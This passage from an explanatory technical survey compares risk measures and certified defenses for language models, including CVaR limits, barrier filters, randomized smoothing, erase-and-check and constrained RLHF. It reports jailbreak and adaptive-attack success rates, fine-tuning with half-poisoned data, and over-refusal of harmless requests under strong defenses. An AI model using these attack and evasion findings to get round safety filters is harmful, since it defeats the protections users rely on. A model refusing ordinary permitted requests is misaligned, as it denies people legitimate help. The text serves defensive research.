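*Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) adds one imaginary case, with the largest possible loss, to the recorded cases, which gives a guarantee for any sample size. The loss must have a known maximum, and the developer must choose t using separate data. The guarantee covers the random draw of the test data and the next case together, so it has no separate confidence level 1 − β. The paper also uses this limit while training a model, and tests it on the financial losses of a battery storage operator.

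Both methods assume that the inputs don't change. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption by having a controller adjust the filter after every answer. The controller computes t + (loss − t)₊/ε for the latest answer, then tightens the filter if the result is above the target and loosens it if the result is below. It also updates t. Even if an attacker chooses the prompts, the CVaR of the first T answers exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by √T.

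In a test on Llama 3.2 3B, the controller had a target average toxicity of 0.1 in the worst 15% of answers. It stayed close to that target even as the researchers made toxic answers more common, while a fixed threshold blocked far more than necessary. But the controller needs each answer's true toxicity soon after the answer is given, and a real assistant would rarely have that information. The guarantee also weakens rapidly as ε shrinks. By the paper's formulas, the possible excess over the target falls to 0.1 after roughly 25,000 answers at ε = 15%, but only after more than 10²⁴ answers at ε = one in a million.

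### Few cases in the tail

A CVaR estimate uses mainly the worst cases, so even a large test may contain little data that is useful for estimating it. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), which fine-tunes language models under chance constraints, reports percentiles of harm scores over 700 prompts. Only seven prompts lie above the 99th percentile, so an average over the worst 1% would depend entirely on them.

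In the example with 1,000 answers, a single answer contributes 92% of the CVaR. If answers that bad occur once in a thousand on average, a new test of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing none, which would give a CVaR estimate of about 1 instead of 10.9. It has a 26% chance of containing two or more, which would give an estimate of about 21 or higher.

For the assistant that answers a billion requests a year, the worst one in a million answers are the worst thousand. Suppose its developer wants to show with 95% confidence that the average harm of these thousand answers is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the developer assumes only that no answer scores above 1, the test must contain about 30 million answers, even if none of them turns out to be harmful. That is ten times as many as a chance constraint with the same ε requires. Extreme-value theory can extrapolate from milder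 cases, but only by assuming a shape for the tail.

If losses have a heavy enough tail, CVaR may not exist. Suppose the probability that harm exceeds a level h falls in proportion to 1/hᵃ. CVaR is then twice the value-at-risk when a is 2, 11 times when a is 1.1, and infinite when a is 1 or less. A developer with only ten cases in the tail can't reliably tell whether a is 2 or 1.1. Physical limits keep the flow on a power line finite, but the harm from one dangerous answer could range from a minor injury to thousands of deaths.

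The certification methods keep the average finite by assuming a maximum score. But if every answer that could kill someone scores 1, the average again doesn't reflect how many people each one could kill.

### No agreed unit of harm

An overload of 20 MW is twice as large as one of 10 MW, and engineers can calculate how much each heats the line, but a toxicity score of 0.8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one of 0.4. Chen and colleagues (2025) note that a sentence scoring 0.85 might be very toxic at work but acceptable in a historical study.

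Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) show in *SHARP* how much the scale matters. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 language models and had three models judge the answers for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the tested models. *SHARP* combines the four scores into a number H between 0 and 1, and also converts H to a logarithmic scale, −log(1 − H). Both scales rank individual answers in the same order. The table gives the results for six of the models.

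| Model | Average harm, log scale | Worst 5%, log scale | Worst 5%, 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 0.772 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 0.962 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 0.965 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 | 0.971 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.895 | 0.967 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 0.998 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower average than Gemini 1.5 Pro but a worse tail, so an average alone can hide a difference in severe failures. The size of such differences depends on the scale. The CVaR of Llama 3.1 405B is five times that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the logarithmic scale but only 1.3 times on the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro does better than Qwen3 235B on one scale and worse on the other, though the gap between them is small. Abhishek and colleagues caution that some neighboring models are statistically indistinguishable.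 They use the scores to compare models, not to measure real-world harm.

A chance constraint doesn't have this problem, because stretching the scale leaves the same answers above the cutoff. A developer who can't justify a harm scale could therefore set several chance constraints, such as limiting the probability of an answer above a moderate level of harm to one in a million, and above a severe level to one in a billion. The judges would have to agree on the two cutoffs, but not on how many times worse a recipe for a nerve agent is than an insult.

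## Robust control

Robust control doesn't use probabilities, unlike chance constraints, scenario bounds and CVaR limits. The designer chooses a set of disturbances, called the uncertainty set, and the system must stay within its limits for every disturbance in the set. (An ambiguity set, by contrast, contains probability distributions.) The N-1 rule works this way, and its uncertainty set contains the loss of each single component. Robust control is useful when nobody knows the probabilities, or when an opponent picks the disturbance, as an attacker picks the prompt for an assistant.

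### The price of the worst case

Suppose ten independent wind farms each contribute a standard deviation of 3.16 MW to the flow on the 100 MW line. The total has a standard deviation of 10 MW. An operator who guards against an error of three standard deviations at every farm at once needs a margin of 10 × 3 × 3.16 = 95 MW, which leaves only 5 MW for the mean flow. Guarding against three standard deviations of the total takes 30 MW and leaves 70 MW. The extra 65 MW protects against all ten farms having errors that large in the same direction at once, which has a probability of about 10⁻²⁹ if the errors are normal.

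The 30 MW margin also has a worst-case interpretation. It covers every combination of errors at the ten farms for which the squared errors, measured in standard deviations, add up to at most 9. Examples are an error of three standard deviations at one farm and none at the others, or about 0.95 at all ten. These combinations form an ellipsoid. If the errors are normal, the ellipsoid contains only 47% of outcomes, but the line overloads in just 0.13%, because most outcomes outside the ellipsoid don't push the flow on this line above its rating.

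Bertsimas and Sim proposed a simpler compromise, the budgeted set, in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). The operator assumes that any farm's error can reach its worst value, but that no more than a certain number of farms do so together. With a budget of four farms, the margin is 4 × 9.5 = 38 MW. A linear scheduling problem stays linear, and the operator can raise the budget to be more cautious or lower it to reduce cost.

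If the errors are independent, symmetric and never larger than the assumed worst value, a budget of Γ farms out of n keeps the probability of an overload below exp(−Γ²/2n). Guaranteeing a probability below 1% requires a budget of 9.6 farms out of ten, but only 96 out of a thousand. A budget therefore reduces the required safety margin most when there are many small, independent disturbances. A budget that assumed independence would have failed in the Texas freeze, because the cold disabled a large share of the power plants at the same time.

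### Errors in the model

Engineers also use uncertainty sets to allow for mistakes in their own models. If a controller keeps a power plant's output on target but the real plant differs from the engineers' model, the controller's signal passes through this difference and causes an unexpected output. The controller reacts to that output, and its reaction passes through the difference again. The gain of a system is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal.

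If the rest of the loop has a peak gain of 0.8 and the model error has a gain of 1.2, each trip around the loop multiplies the signal by at most 0.96. The signal dies out, although its total effect can reach 25 times the original disturbance. If the model error has a gain of 1.25, the product is 1 and the signal may never die out. The small-gain condition therefore guarantees stability for every model error with a gain below 1/0.8 = 1.25, so the engineer only needs to know how large the error can be.

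The small-gain condition can be too cautious when the errors sit in separate parts of the system. Suppose signals pass from one generator to a second with a gain of 4, and back with a gain of 0.04. The peak gain is 4, so the condition guarantees stability only for model errors with gains below 0.25. But if each generator's error affects only that generator, a signal must pass through both to return to its starting point, and the two gains multiply to 0.16. The loop then stays stable as long as both errors have gains below 2.5, ten times the previous limit. The structured singular value accounts for this by considering only errors with the assumed structure. It is the reciprocal of the size of the smallest such error that makes the loop unstable, so here it is 0.4. Computing it exactly is NP-hard in general, so engineers usually compute upper and lower bounds instead.

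Robust control developed partly because controllers that were optimal on average could fail when the model was slightly wrong. In the 1970s, a standard method called LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) control minimized the average of squared deviations and control effort under normally distributed noise. Engineers hoped that the resulting controllers would also tolerate some error in the model. John Doyle's *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (1978) showed that the method does not guarantee any such tolerance. In his counterexample, which has only two state variables, one choice of penalty weights and noise levels gives a system that becomes unstable if the real actuator responds over 1% more strongly than in the model. Other choices shrink this margin toward zero.

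### Tubes and barriers

Predictive control, the method used for the simulated Boeing 747, plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Tube-based control makes it robust by adding a feedback controller that keeps the real system within a fixed distance of the plan, and the planner tightens every limit by that distance. Suppose wind can push the flow on the line up to 5 MW off plan in each step, and feedback halves any existing deviation. The deviation can't exceed 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 MW, so a plan that stays below 90 MW keeps the real flow below 100 MW. Without feedback, the deviation could reach 50 MW after ten steps.

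A control barrier function works one step at a time and can be added to an existing controller. The designer defines a function h that is positive or zero when the system is safe, such as the unused capacity on the line. A filter then checks each proposed action and requires that

h(next state) ≥ γ h(current state), with γ between 0 and 1.

With γ = 0.8, the unused capacity can shrink by at most a fifth in each step. If the flow is 90 MW and the operator proposes to raise it by 5 MW, the filter allows only 2 MW. It lets any reduction through unchanged. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes such filters as a way to correct commands that a language model sends to physical equipment.

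The filter needs a model that predicts how each action changes h. If the wind could add another 5 MW before the next step, the filter would have to lower the flow by 3 MW to keep 8 MW unused in the worst case. The filter also needs a safe action to be available. If the generators can reduce the flow by only 1 MW per step, they can't make the 3 MW cut in time, and the filter should have started reducing the flow earlier.

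### Barriers in text generation

Miyaoka and Inoue's *CBF-LLM* (2024) applies a barrier function to a language model's output. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and a classifier supplies h. Their later paper, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025), tests the filter on Llama 3 8B, aiming to keep the text positive in tone. In that test, h is the classifier's score for "positive" minus the higher of its scores for "neutral" and "negative". If h is 0.5 and γ is 0.8, the filter blocks every token that would bring h below 0.4.

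The prompts were the first five tokens of 50 Reddit comments that began positively but that the unfiltered model continued non-positively. Another language model rated the positiveness of the resulting texts, which averaged 0.242 without the filter and between 0.350 and 0.385 for γ from 0 to 0.8. At γ = 1, where h may never fall, the average rose to 0.660, but the filter rejected about 10,500 tokens per text instead of a few hundred, and one text broke down into a string of hashtags. The filter can guarantee only that its own classifier rates the text as acceptable, and the modest scores at lower γ suggest that another model often does not.

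The classifier also has to score unfinished sentences, so it may block a sentence that starts badly but would have ended well. Miyaoka and Inoue therefore tried checking three tokens at a time. With two candidate continuations at each step, none of the filtered texts were non-positive, compared with 30% when the system just chose the better of two candidates.

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies barriers inside the model instead. It trains small neural networks to recognize when the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes as it writes, are unsafe. When a state looks unsafe, the method moves it slightly toward the safe region, which takes about 2.4 milliseconds per token. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on harmful requests kept out of training. The researchers trained the barriers on nine known kinds of attack, but not on the adaptive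 attack, which optimizes its prompts against the defended model.

| Model | Known attacks, undefended | Known attacks, defended | Adaptive attack, undefended | Adaptive attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

Stronger corrections helped against the adaptive attack but made the model less useful. On Qwen2, making them 30 times stronger cut the attack's success rate from 25% to 1%, but the share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from 29% to 70%, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56% to 44%. Even at the default strength, its accuracy on math problems had dropped from 25% to 13%. Tran and colleagues prove that their correction satisfies the barrier condition, but the proof holds only near the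 current hidden state and only for the barrier the network has learned, and it doesn't cover the text itself.

Other researchers have proved stronger results about simpler models. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) models a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, as a continuous process in which depth plays the role of time. It shows that steering only the first token is generally enough to keep the last one in a safe set, but it does not design the controller.

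Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, build a controller for this idealized model and add a safety margin. As in tube-based control, they tighten the constraint enough to absorb the largest disturbance. They tested it in 150 runs of a toy transformer with two tokens, a toxicity limit of 0.5 and a required margin of 0.1. In the median run, the ordinary barrier filter let the toxicity score come within 0.08 of the limit, while the new filter kept it 0.34 away. Even so, 1.3% of runs entered the margin, which the theorem rules out. A likely reason is that the theorem assumes continuous corrections, while a computer makes them in steps. Singh and colleagues state that their guarantees don't apply to deployed language models.

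### Certificates for edited prompts

Another group of methods uses an uncertainty set containing every prompt that an attacker could produce by changing a limited number of characters or tokens. Randomized smoothing, which began as a defense for image classifiers, classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote.

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, an attacker can replace any five, and a classifier votes on many copies of the prompt, each of which keeps ten tokens at random and hides the rest. About 58% of copies contain none of the attacker's tokens, so the attacker can influence at most 42% of the votes. If the classifier would label 95% of the copies of the original prompt as harmful, at least 53% of the votes still go to "harmful" after any such attack. The proof does not depend on how the classifier works. *SMSR* (2026) applies the same argument to an AI agent's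 stored memories, where the attacker controls a limited number of entries.

SmoothLLM uses voting to protect a language model against adversarial suffixes, strings that an automated search adds to a harmful request to make the model comply. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes tests in which inserting characters or overwriting a block of them, at a rate of 10% of the suffix, reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM therefore makes several copies of each prompt, changes random characters in each, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority. If each copy has a 70% chance of defeating the attack, the vote succeeds 92% of the time with 11 copies and 97% with 21.

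The certificate assumes that changing some known number of characters in the suffix always breaks the attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, argue that this rarely holds in practice. They allow the attack to survive with a small probability estimated from data, so the certificate now depends on that probability.

Erase-and-check has a simpler guarantee. It deletes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a chosen maximum, and runs a harm filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. If the filter flags any version, the system rejects the prompt. When an attacker adds a suffix no longer than the maximum, one of the shortened versions is the original harmful request. The system therefore detects attacked requests at least as often as the filter detects the same requests without a suffix. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap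 and Tripathy, 2026) cites certified detection rates of 92% and 99% for two versions of the filter.

The guarantee covers every short suffix, but the 99% is an average over a sample of harmful requests. One request in a hundred gets past the filter with no suffix, and an attacker can look for those. Checking many versions also increases false alarms. With a maximum suffix length of 20 tokens, the filter checks 21 versions of each prompt. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its mistakes were independent, the system would reject 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure would usually be lower because the versions are similar.

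### Certificates for any prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, put every possible prompt in the uncertainty set and limit the answers instead. Their method, VALID, is meant for assistants with a narrow subject, such as medical questions. It adds a small guide model, trained only on text about that subject, which never sees the user's prompt. The system works as follows:

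1. The main model L proposes an answer y to the prompt x.
2. The guide model G computes the probability G(y) that it would have written the same answer.
3. The system accepts y only if L(y|x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ G(y), where N is the number of tokens in y and k is a setting.
4. Otherwise the main model tries again, and after T rejected answers the system declines to respond.

On each try, the system can output y only if the main model's probability of writing it is at most 2ᵏᴺ G(y). By the union bound, the probability that the system outputs y within T tries is at most T × 2ᵏᴺ × G(y). This bound doesn't depend on the prompt, so no attack can push the probability above it.

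For example, with a 20-token answer, k = 5 and a single try, the factor 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. If the answer is off-topic and the guide model gives each token an average probability of one in a thousand, G(y) is 10⁻⁶⁰, so no prompt can produce this exact answer with a probability above about 10⁻³⁰. If the answer is medical and the guide model gives each token a probability of one in 20, the bound is above 1 and the system always accepts the answer.

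Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions with Llama 3 8B and a guide model of 184 million parameters. They set k so that the bound was at most 10⁻⁵ for every answer in a set of off-topic examples. The system then rejected 15% of good medical answers. On a medical benchmark, where a correct answer counted only if the system also accepted it, the score fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, the score fell to 47.7%.

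Each of these bounds applies to one exact wording. An off-topic answer with 20 places where either of two words would do has about a million versions. With a bound of 10⁻¹⁰ on each, their total probability could be as high as 10⁻⁴. A violation limit for the assistant applies to the total probability of all forbidden answers. Emde and colleagues note that nobody can compute this total because there are far too many such answers, so they check the bound on a finite set of examples instead.

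The guide model also checks the subject of an answer, not whether it is correct or safe. It often can't distinguish a true medical statement from a similar one with the opposite meaning. "Once a year" is a sensible answer to a question about tax returns, but a tax assistant might also give it to someone asking how often to shower. The method doesn't suit a general-purpose assistant, which has no narrow subject to enforce.

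### Distance, meaning and model error

As with ambiguity sets, the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much a prompt's meaning has changed. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are more than 10¹⁷ ways to replace three tokens, and most produce nonsense. But these replacements don't include the same request rewritten as a story or spread over several messages. Pratap and colleagues tested six defenses against attacks written in ordinary language and found that the defenses' assumptions generally did not hold.

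A larger edit budget doesn't solve this, because an attacker can rephrase a request in unlimited ways. An engineer can justify an uncertainty set for a wind farm on physical grounds, since its output must lie between zero and its capacity, but no similar limit applies to what an attacker can write.

Language models also lack a trusted model with a bounded error. The small-gain condition requires a numerical error bound, such as 1.25, which engineers can often find by measuring how a real plant responds at different frequencies. The barrier methods for text need a similar bound on their classifiers' errors, and Singh and colleagues show how to include it in the calculation. If the classifier's toxicity score is never wrong by more than 0.04, a margin of 0.1 still leaves 0.06. But the bound must also hold for texts that an attacker chooses because the classifier misjudges them. Tests on a sample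 can show that large errors are rare, but this supports only a chance constraint, and someone must still decide which prompts to sample.

The methods fit better when an AI agent's actions have measurable results. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) defines failure by outcomes such as a collision or a bank balance below the user's monthly cost of living. The distance to failure is then measured in meters or dollars, and rewording a request doesn't change it. The paper's filter estimates how close the agent will come to failure even if it does its best to avoid failing from then on. When a proposed action is too risky, a fallback policy chooses a safer one, because refusing to act can itself be dangerous. For example, an agent that refuses to steer a car may cause a crash.

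In simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, the filter detected dangerous actions more reliably than guardrails trained on text labels, without making the agents worse at their tasks. But Pandya and colleagues trained both the risk estimate and the fallback policy by reinforcement learning, so their filter only approximates the ideal one. The distance to failure has a natural unit here, but the error in predicting it has no proven bound.

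## Training a language model under a violation limit

The scenario approach doesn't cover ordinary training, but a developer can build a limit into the training procedure. Most such methods limit the average harm of the model's answers rather than how often harmful answers occur.

### Limits on average harm

Developers commonly train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. If one reward covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, the model can trade one for the other in ways nobody chose. Dai and colleagues separated the two in 2023 with a method called Safe RLHF. As Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*,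 it uses a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, and solves

maximize E[ reward ] subject to E[ cost ] ≤ 0.

E is an average over prompts and sampled answers. Safe RLHF trains the cost model to give harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. Another term keeps the language model close to its starting point.

Developers usually enforce the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which sets how heavily training penalizes harm. Training maximizes E[reward] − λ E[cost], and raises λ while the average cost is over the developer's limit and lowers it otherwise. Suppose a more detailed answer to a risky question adds 1 to the reward and 0.3 to the cost. At λ = 2 the detail is worth including, because 1 − 0.6 is positive, but at λ = 5 it isn't, because 1 − 1.5 is negative.

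Much of the later work improves this search. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that adjusting the model and the multiplier together often fails to converge. It instead alternates between optimizing the model for the current multiplier and updating the multiplier, and proves that the result is close to the best possible, with a gap that depends on what the model's weights can represent. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) trains directly on preference pairs, which reduces the number of models to train from three to two. It also bounds how far the result can exceed the cost limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged. It estimates one multiplier from a small calibration set and uses it to score candidate answers.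 *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still treats a cap on expected cost as the standard formulation.

A model can meet a limit on its average cost even when harmful answers are common. If 60% of answers have a cost of −1 and the other 40% are harmful, with a cost of +1, the average is −0.2, which meets the limit. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) objects to average limits because good answers can offset toxic ones.

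Ruling out negative costs helps, but a model can still meet a limit on average cost while committing frequent violations. *Beyond Average Safety*, by Entesari and Fazlyab, proves this with a two-point distribution. Suppose any cost above 0.1 is a violation and the average cost is limited to 0.05. If 40% of answers have a cost of 0.12 and the rest have a cost of 0, the average is 0.048, so the model meets the limit with a violation rate of 40%. By Markov's inequality, the violation rate is at most the average cost divided by 0.1, so a limit of 0.05 on the average keeps the rate to at most 50%, and a limit of 0.005 keeps it to at most 5%. A developer can therefore limit how often violations occur by setting a small enough limit on the average of a nonnegative cost.

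A more direct fix, in principle, is to assign a cost of 1 to every violation and 0 to every other answer. The average cost is then the violation probability, and the constraint in Safe RLHF becomes a chance constraint. Reinforcement learning can handle a cost that jumps from 0 to 1, because the probability of each answer still changes smoothly with the weights. But the model learns to avoid violations only from the ones it produces in training. At a violation probability of one in a million, only about one in 7,800 batches of 128 answers would contain a violation. A graded cost gives the model something to learn from in every batch.

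### Adding confidence

Safe RLHF offers no assurance that the trained model meets even the average limit on new prompts. Chittepu and colleagues add one in a method called HC-RLHF:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety test set.
2. Train under a stricter constraint, in which the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below the limit.
3. Run the finished model on the safety test set and compute an upper confidence bound on its average cost.
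4. Release the model only if the bound is below the limit. Otherwise report that no solution was found.

Suppose the test set has 4,000 prompts and costs have a standard deviation of 5. The 90% upper bound is then 0.1 above the measured average cost, so that average must be −0.1 or lower for a model to pass a limit of 0. The stricter constraint in step 2 makes the model more likely to pass.

Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, allowing a 10% chance of releasing an unsafe model, and no run released one. If the true chance had been 10%, 30 runs in a row without an unsafe release would happen only 4% of the time. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model once at each of five limits, from 0 down to −12. Safe RLHF missed the two strictest limits, while HC-RLHF met all five. When GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 test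 prompts for harmlessness, it picked HC-RLHF's in 46% of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 29%.

The confidence applies to the average cost, so the 60–40 example above would pass this test too. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the extra terms that Safe RLHF uses to push the costs of harmful answers above zero. Adding 10 to every cost would leave the comparisons unchanged, so a limit of 0 doesn't correspond to any particular amount of harm. The proof also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test.

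### Training on the worst answers

Another approach trains directly on the tail using CVaR, the average over the worst fraction of cases. *Risk-Averse Finetuning* introduced RA-RLHF, which ranks sampled answers by reward and updates the model using the lowest-scoring ones. Training starts with nearly all the answers and later narrows to the worst, so that the model first learns to be useful.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares RA-RLHF models trained at different risk levels. In one test, Pythia-70M, a very small model, had to continue text prompts without becoming toxic. Before fine-tuning, the worst 20% of its continuations had an average toxicity of 0.46. Training on the worst 90%, which is close to ordinary RLHF, lowered this to 0.29, and training on the worst 10% lowered it to 0.11. More cautious training reduced performance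 on a task that rewarded positive movie reviews, where the model trained on the worst 10% scored 0.79 over the worst 80% of its answers, compared with 0.89 for the model trained on the worst 90%.

RA-RLHF needs a separate model for each risk level. Liu and colleagues train one model that takes the risk level as an input, so a medical service could choose a low level and a creative-writing service a high one. At levels it hadn't seen in training, the model nearly matched models trained for those levels. On one safety benchmark, its score over the worst 20% of answers was 8.54, compared with 8.58 for the specialized model.

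Both methods optimize the tail, but neither sets a limit that it must meet. They also compute CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts. If 1% of prompts always got the most harmful answer possible and the rest always got harmless ones, this average would be only 1% of the maximum harm, whereas the CVaR of all answers together, at ε = 1%, would equal the maximum. The training therefore addresses rare harmful answers to a given prompt much better than it addresses rare prompts that consistently get harmful answers. The smallest fraction Liu and colleagues trained on was 10%, and going far below that would require many more sampled answers per prompt.

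### Limiting how many examples get worse

Entesari and Fazlyab impose a chance constraint during fine-tuning, in which a developer further trains a model that has already had safety training on a new task. Fine-tuning can undo the earlier safety training even when the new data is harmless, and a few harmful examples can do much more damage.

Their method compares the new model with a reference model, the one from before fine-tuning. It uses a safety dataset of prompts, each paired with a safe answer. The degradation on example i is

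Δᵢ = log P_ref(safe answer i) − log P_new(safe answer i),

where P is the probability that a model would write exactly that answer. A degradation of 0.1 means that this probability has fallen by about 10%. The constraint allows at most a fraction ε of the examples to have a degradation above a threshold τ.

Gradient-based training can't use this fraction as it stands. The fraction jumps when an example crosses the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so it gives no indication of which way to move the weights. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with the average of a ramp with slope b:

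max( 1 + b(Δᵢ − τ), 0 ).

This is the function behind the CVaR limit, but with the slope fixed in advance instead of chosen to make the bound as tight as possible. Its average is also never below the true fraction of violations, so keeping the average at or below ε enforces the chance constraint on the dataset.

Let L be the loss on the new task and g the average of the ramp minus ε, so that g must stay at or below zero. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction −∇L, which reduces the task loss fastest. The method moves them in the direction

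−∇L − λ∇g, with λ = max( 0, (κg − ∇g·∇L) / ‖∇g‖² ).

This is a barrier filter applied to the weights instead of the text. The constant κ controls how quickly training may use the remaining allowance, and Entesari and Fazlyab set κ so that a single step may use all of it. Suppose the ramp average is 3% and the limit is 5%. A step that would raise the average to 4% goes ahead unchanged. If a step would raise it to 8%, the filter subtracts just enough of ∇g from the step to hold the average at 5%. A Lagrange multiplier reacts only after the model has exceeded the limit.

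### Results with half the data poisoned

The experiments used Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model first had safety training on 5,000 safe answers, which also served as the safety dataset for the constraint. It was then fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a task, half of which had been replaced with harmful requests and harmful answers. The three tasks were judging whether movie reviews are positive (SST-2), sorting news stories by topic (AG News) and solving school math problems (GSM8K). Afterward, each model answered 700 new harmful prompts. An answer counted as harmful if a classifier gave it more than a 40% probability of being harmful.

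The table shows the share of harmful answers before and after fine-tuning on SST-2. The last two columns are averages over three runs.

| Model | Original | After safety training | After plain fine-tuning | After constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.0% | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4% | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% |

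The constraint kept every model's rate close to its level before fine-tuning, and the differences of about one point from the safety-trained models are within the noise. When the harmful share of the data rose from 5% to 50%, the rate for Qwen-3.5-4B rose only from 31.1% to 34.0% with the constraint, compared with a rise from 42.5% to 54.6% under plain fine-tuning.

The method reduced accuracy much more on the math problems than on SST-2. Qwen-3.5-4B reached 95.7% on SST-2, against 97.3% with plain fine-tuning, but only 26.7% on the math problems, against 63.3%, though two other defenses that kept harm equally low scored below 14% in math. The method's math accuracy also varied a lot between runs. In a separate comparison it was 14.0%, below the model's 17.0% before fine-tuning, and the model gave harmful answers to 30.3% of the prompts. A version with a Lagrange multiplier scored 15.5% in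 that comparison but gave harmful answers to 38.0% of the prompts.

### What the 5% limit controls

The main experiments used a threshold of 0.1, a slope of 10 and a limit of 5%. With these settings the ramp simplifies, because 1 + 10(Δ − 0.1) = 10Δ. The constraint becomes

average of max(Δᵢ, 0) ≤ 0.005.

This is a cap on average degradation, counting improvements as zero. The 5% limit on frequency follows from Markov's inequality, since 0.005/0.1 = 5%. The method therefore enforces a strict average limit, although *Beyond Average Safety* presents it as an alternative to average limits. It is still better than the average it replaces, because gains on some examples can't offset losses on others. It also limits the average degradation of the worst 5% of examples to 0.1. But it can stop training even when violations are very rare. One example in a thousand with a degradation of 5 would be enough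 to reach the cap, at a violation rate of 0.1%.

A more serious problem is that the constraint applies to changes from the reference model, not to the overall rate of harmful answers. After training under a 5% limit, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 77.6% of the test prompts, which was possible because the reference model's rate was already 78.6%. For two of the three models, the safety training itself had raised the rate of harmful answers, and the constraint then preserved the higher rate.

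Degradation is also a weak measure of change in behavior. A model has only a tiny probability of writing one particular safe answer word for word, and that probability can stay the same while harmful answers become more likely. This mattered when Entesari and Fazlyab repeated the experiment with reference models that had received a stronger form of safety training, called Antibody. Fine-tuning on SST-2 under the same constraint raised the harmful-answer rate of Qwen-3.5-4B from 20.4% to 37.8%, and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 42.6% to 63.5%. Entesari and Fazlyab conclude that the measure misses part of what the stronger training added, and suggest that such models may need a lower threshold, which they did not try.

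Loosening the violation limit ε barely changed how often Qwen-3.5-4B gave harmful answers. The rates were 31.3%, 32.0%, 30.0% and 31.4% at limits of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. A developer therefore can't use ε in this method to choose a rate of harmful answers.

Even the limit on degradation holds only approximately. Each training step estimates g from ten safety examples. If 5% of all examples were over the threshold, 60% of such batches would contain none of them. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest tightening the constraint by a buffer to allow for this noise. The derivation also assumes plain gradient steps, while the experiments used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight. Because the safety dataset is fixed, the constraint does not cover prompts outside it. Entesari and Fazlyab propose scoring the model's own answers during training instead, which would bring the constraint much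 closer to a limit on violations.

### Choosing among finished answers

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, place the chance constraint on the choice of output. Their framework can work with any AI model that proposes actions. For a language model, it works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 candidate answers to the prompt.
2. A safety classifier labels each candidate harmless or harmful.
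3. The framework estimates the probability that an answer labeled harmless is in fact harmful, using "internal test data", a large set of answers with known labels.
4. If a conservative bound on this probability is below ε, the system returns one of the candidates labeled harmless. Otherwise, or if there are none, it returns a fixed refusal.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule, so it needs a prior, which is the share of candidates that are harmful before the classifier sees them. Suppose the classifier passes 0.1% of harmful answers and 90% of harmless ones. If half the candidates are harmful, 0.11% of the answers that pass are harmful. That falls to 0.01% if 10% of candidates are harmful, and rises to 1% if 90% are. The developer has to supply the prior, which shifts more than the other numbers when attackers arrive.

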